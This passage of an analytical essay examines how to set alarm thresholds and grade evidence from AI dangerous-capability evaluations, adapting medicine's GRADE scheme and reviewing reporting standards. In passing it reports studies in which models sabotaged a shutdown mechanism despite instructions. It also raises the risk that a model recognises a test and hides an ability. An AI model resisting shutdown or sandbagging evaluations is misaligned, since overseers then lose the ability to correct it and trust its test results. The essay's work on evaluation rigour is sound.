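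False alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. If one in ten tested models is dangerous and the alarm is set at two successes in ten, about 70% of alarms will be false. If staff get used to this and dismiss one real alarm in ten, they will miss 11% of dangerous models, twice as many as if they had set the alarm at three successes and always acted on it.

A written threshold can also stop working as a warning if many models meet it and nothing follows. In April 2026, Anthropic said that on a very literal reading of its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, many models already gave "significant help". It argued, perhaps correctly, that this reading didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording.

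People who favour low bars worry more about capabilities advancing faster than the tests. Bova and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the pace of progress and competition between developers can both cause testing to fall behind, or stop anyone from acting on good results. They recommend dividing investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, so that a sudden jump in capabilities doesn't go unmeasured. Anterola and colleagues add that if one company adopts a weaker trigger, the others come under pressure to match it. This is also an objection to Google's argument about similar models, since each developer could cite the others' weak protections to justify its own.

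*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led project, separates the threshold for reporting a capability from the threshold for pausing development. Staff would have to report a capability well before it became dangerous enough to justify a pause, and the reporting threshold would start out very conservative. A false alarm would then lead to a report and a review. This makes a low reporting threshold much easier to defend, but it doesn't settle where to set the threshold for a pause.

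The amount of evidence needed depends partly on whose losses count. A developer bears most of the losses from a delay, while the public would suffer most of the harm from an attack. If the developer would bear only a tenth of that harm, a loss ratio of 100 for society is a loss ratio of 10 for the developer. In the ten-task example, a developer that considered only its own losses would set the alarm at two successes instead of one, and would miss about ten times as many dangerous models.

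## Can medicine's grading of evidence be adapted to AI evaluations?

A developer that applies the loss-ratio rule must state how strong its evidence is, but AI evaluators have no agreed scale for this. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several grading schemes and reporting standards, often based on those used in medicine. Each covers part of the problem, such as the kind of claim, the method of observation, or the completeness of the report.

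### Grading claims and cases

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2026) proposes three levels of evidence for studies of misaligned behaviour such as deception. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at some rate in a stated setup. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has harmful effects in realistic use. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens, which requires experiments that change the suspected cause.

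The level of evidence needed depends on what someone wants to claim or do. Behavioural evidence can justify monitoring a model or disclosing a problem. Functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting the model, and a safety case that must hold in new conditions needs causal evidence. A study can establish a cause without showing any harm, so the levels don't form a single ranking.

For dangerous capabilities, solved test cases would be behavioural evidence, and an uplift trial would be closer to functional evidence. But the levels don't show how strong the evidence is, because one solved case and a thousand would both count as behavioural. Behavioural results can also depend on how they are scored. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same model outputs with different AI judges and cutoffs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

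Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, stays closer to the medical case report. Jeong, who has a medical degree, sets out a 13-section format for describing a model's behavioural problems, with sections for the model's history, other possible explanations and treatment. Each case also gets one of four levels:

- **Level 1:** an anecdote or the model's own account.
- **Level 2:** structured observation with partial controls.
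- **Level 3:** a controlled experiment that changes one thing, repeated by the same group.
- **Level 4:** the same, with replication by another group.

Eight of Jeong's 20 cases are at Level 1, eleven at Level 2, one at Level 3 and none at Level 4. All eight Level 1 cases come from a single AI agent that posted about its own behaviour on a social platform, so they are closer to eight observations of one patient than to a series of eight patients.

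A scale like this rates how well an experiment was done, but not how far its result carries over to other settings. In the Level 3 case, competitive instructions cut a model's rate of cooperation in a game about trust from 95% to 20%. But across five games, Jeong's index of how far instructions override a model's default behaviour ranged from 0.75 to 0.10. None of the 20 cases tests a dangerous capability, although the same levels would work for one that did.

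### Scoring real model reports

Two other schemes cover what developers publish, and researchers have checked both against real disclosures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting automated tests of chemical and biological knowledge. For example, a report should give the number of test items, the exact model version, how closely human graders agreed, and the scores that would rule a capability in or out. Reviewers give a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. A developer can omit hazardous details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them.

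The score measures only reporting. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet the standard even if the evaluation it describes is badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to find the flaws. The standard also excludes expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which provide much of the small-sample evidence on biological weapons.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the standard, then applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, and eight of those were fully met. No single test met that many. The best-reported test for Claude Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best-reported test for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

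No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. One of Anthropic's tests had 33 private questions about biological weapons, and without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the test required reasoning or only recall.

Another omission affected the meaning of a score. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but it had used an easier format with one correct option per question. When the test's makers later required every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues caution that they reviewed only three reports, all from spring 2025, and that other reviewers might score some items differently.

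Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for tests that found nothing harmful. The entries include the number of independent trials, the number of harmful results, the detection rate on a positive control and the strongest claim the result supports. Kaur says developers already have the data they need to fill in the template.

In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one rate of harmful behaviour reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the disclosures reported how far the trials depended on one another. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows why this matters. It reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt. Because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, readers can't work out how often a user would receive one.

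### Grading a series of ten cases

Unlike GRADE, these schemes don't rate how certain a particular claim is. GRADE can be tried on an invented example in which a virologist writes ten problems, each describing a harmless laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. The model must find the fault and suggest a fix. The virologist settles the list in advance and keeps it private. The model gets one attempt at each problem. The developer reports all ten results and has run no other set of this kind.

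Three other experts mark the answers independently, and the majority decides. The model solves seven of the ten problems. The experts agree on every answer except one of the seven successes, on which they split two to one. The three failures are the only problems that require interpreting a photograph.

Three other facts will matter for the grade. An older model, known to lack the skill, fails all ten problems. The new model solves only four with a tenth of the computing budget. Its safeguards were on during the main test and cut short one of the three failed answers.

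The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* calls for a separate rating for each important outcome. Here, each claim takes the place of an outcome:

- **Can do:** the model can solve written troubleshooting problems.
- **Does at a given rate:** it would solve about 70% of the problems a beginner would meet.
- **Cannot do:** it can't diagnose a fault from a photograph.

Under GRADE, the series would start at low certainty, like other non-randomised evidence. It seems fairer to start all of these claims at high certainty, because they are about what one model does, not how much it changes an outcome. The table applies GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating and three for raising it, as Kolaski and colleagues list them.

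| Reason | Can do | Does at a given rate | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | No change: experts agreed on six successes | No change: the disputed answer moves the score only to 6 of 10 | Down one: weak elicitation, and a category chosen after the results |
| Inconsistency | No change: failures don't cancel successes | No change: the photographs explain the failures | No change: all three failed |
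| Indirectness | No change: the claim covers only written problems | Down one: a specialist chose the problems, not beginners | Down one: a user could describe the photograph in words |
| Imprecision | No change: one genuine success is enough | Down one: the interval is 40% to 89% | Down one: the true rate could be 63% |
| Publication bias | No change: no other set went unreported | No change | No change |
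| Large effect | Supports the claim: the older model solved none | Shows only that the rate is well above zero | No support: both models failed |
| Dose-response gradient | Supports the claim: more computing, more successes | Shows that the rate depends on the budget | Counts against it: a larger budget might bring success |
| Bias against the finding | Supports the claim: safeguards could only lower the score | Suggests that 70% is too low | No support: safeguards may explain a failure |
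| **Final certainty** | **High** | **Low** | **Very low** |

The ten cases are strong evidence that the model can do something but almost worthless as evidence that it can't, so a single grade would mislead. The three reasons for raising a rating also apply differently to each claim. Leaving safeguards on during testing makes successes more convincing and failures less so. A bias could strengthen the claim that the model can't do something only if the bias favoured success, as when the model fails despite a hint in the prompt.

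Small changes in wording can change the grade. If "can do" meant helping a beginner grow a virus, the written answers would be much less direct evidence, and the rating might fall by two levels. If the decision depended only on whether the model solves more than 25% of such problems, the wide interval would no longer matter, because even at 6 of 10 it starts at 31%. The middle claim would then rise to moderate. This fits the GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook*, which defines certainty for a guideline as confidence that the estimates are adequate to support a recommendation.

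The "cannot do" rating could rise too, but that would take more work. The evaluator could write 30 photograph problems, check that a capable reference model solves most of them, and try several prompts and tools on the new model with its safeguards off. If the new model still failed all 30, the upper bound on its success rate would fall from 63% to 9.5%. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests in general are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

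### Where the comparison with medicine fails

An evaluator can restart a model from the same point as often as necessary and change one sentence, while a doctor can't return a patient to the moment before treatment and try something else. This makes other explanations for a result much easier to test in AI evaluations than in medicine. Gupta and colleagues describe a study in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even though the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Other researchers traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

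People who grade medical evidence can excuse a case report for not repeating the treatment, since doing so might be dangerous or impossible. Graders of AI evaluations should be stricter, because rerunning a surprising case is usually easy. Even so, rerunning the same few cases doesn't make up for having so few.

AI evidence also goes out of date sooner, because developers replace models within months, whereas a drug is the same molecule ten years after its trial. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in academic evaluations with the best model available at the time of testing. In 746 papers that gave the test date, the typical model was 3.5 points behind on an index of general capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart on that index. The gap was 10.5 points across a larger group of 12,668 papers, but the researchers had to estimate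 most of the test dates.

Developers usually test their own newest models, so their results are up to date when they publish them. A success remains true of the model that achieved it, but a failure may stop being informative once someone builds a better tool, even if the model stays the same. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that when a company builds on someone else's model, the supplier may update it without notice. A grade for an AI evaluation should therefore include the model version, the tools and the date, and a "cannot do" grade should lapse unless someone repeats the test.

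Unlike a tumour in a trial, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Kaur warns that a detection rate measured on a positive control will be too high if the new model hides its ability and the control doesn't, so failing to find a dangerous capability is weaker evidence than it seems. This could count as a risk of bias under GRADE, but it should mostly affect claims that a model lacks an ability, because recognising a test doesn't enable a model to solve a problem that is beyond it.

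Medicine has much more experience than AI with conflicts of interest. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. An AI developer has a similar conflict when it tests a model it wants to sell. GRADE has no separate criterion for who funded a study, though reviewers can lower a rating if researchers reported outcomes selectively (risk of bias) or left whole studies unpublished (publication bias). That seems too lenient for AI, where the developer often writes the test, runs it, grades it and decides what to publish.

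Outside checks are still rare in related research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an audit or outside red-teaming of its main claim. With only ten papers and one person coding them, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety claims, with secure access to non-public information. A grading scheme could reserve its highest rating for claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability when such an auditor has verified them. Claims that a model has a dangerous ability need this less, since a developer has little reason to invent one, though it may exaggerate one to advertise its model.

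### False precision and delay

The ten-case example gives some support to the objection that formal grades make a judgement look like a measurement. If all three claims had started at low, as GRADE's usual rule requires, the large effect could have raised "can do" to high, but the other two would both have ended at very low, so the difference between those two grades came from the choice of starting point.

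A scheme can reduce this risk by presenting its grades only as an order. *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates software agents, records how well an agent does separately from the strength of the evidence, and makes clear that the evidence level is not a probability. Publishing the reasons for a grade of "low", such as "down one for indirectness", also helps, because readers can then disagree with that step instead of having to accept or reject the whole judgement. An expert who writes "we are fairly confident" without a scale has made the same judgements without showing them to the reader.

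The more serious objection is that demands for better evidence can delay urgent action. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people used such demands to delay regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. They reply that weak evidence can justify action, including monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but that nobody should describe the evidence as settled. GRADE also allows action on weak evidence, because it separates evidence from recommendations.

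That reply assumes decision-makers will read more than the label, and a company that opposes a rule could easily quote "low certainty" out of context. Stating the claim beside the grade makes this harder. Very low certainty that a model lacks a dangerous skill is a reason to keep the safeguards on, even though "very low certainty" alone sounds like a reason to wait.
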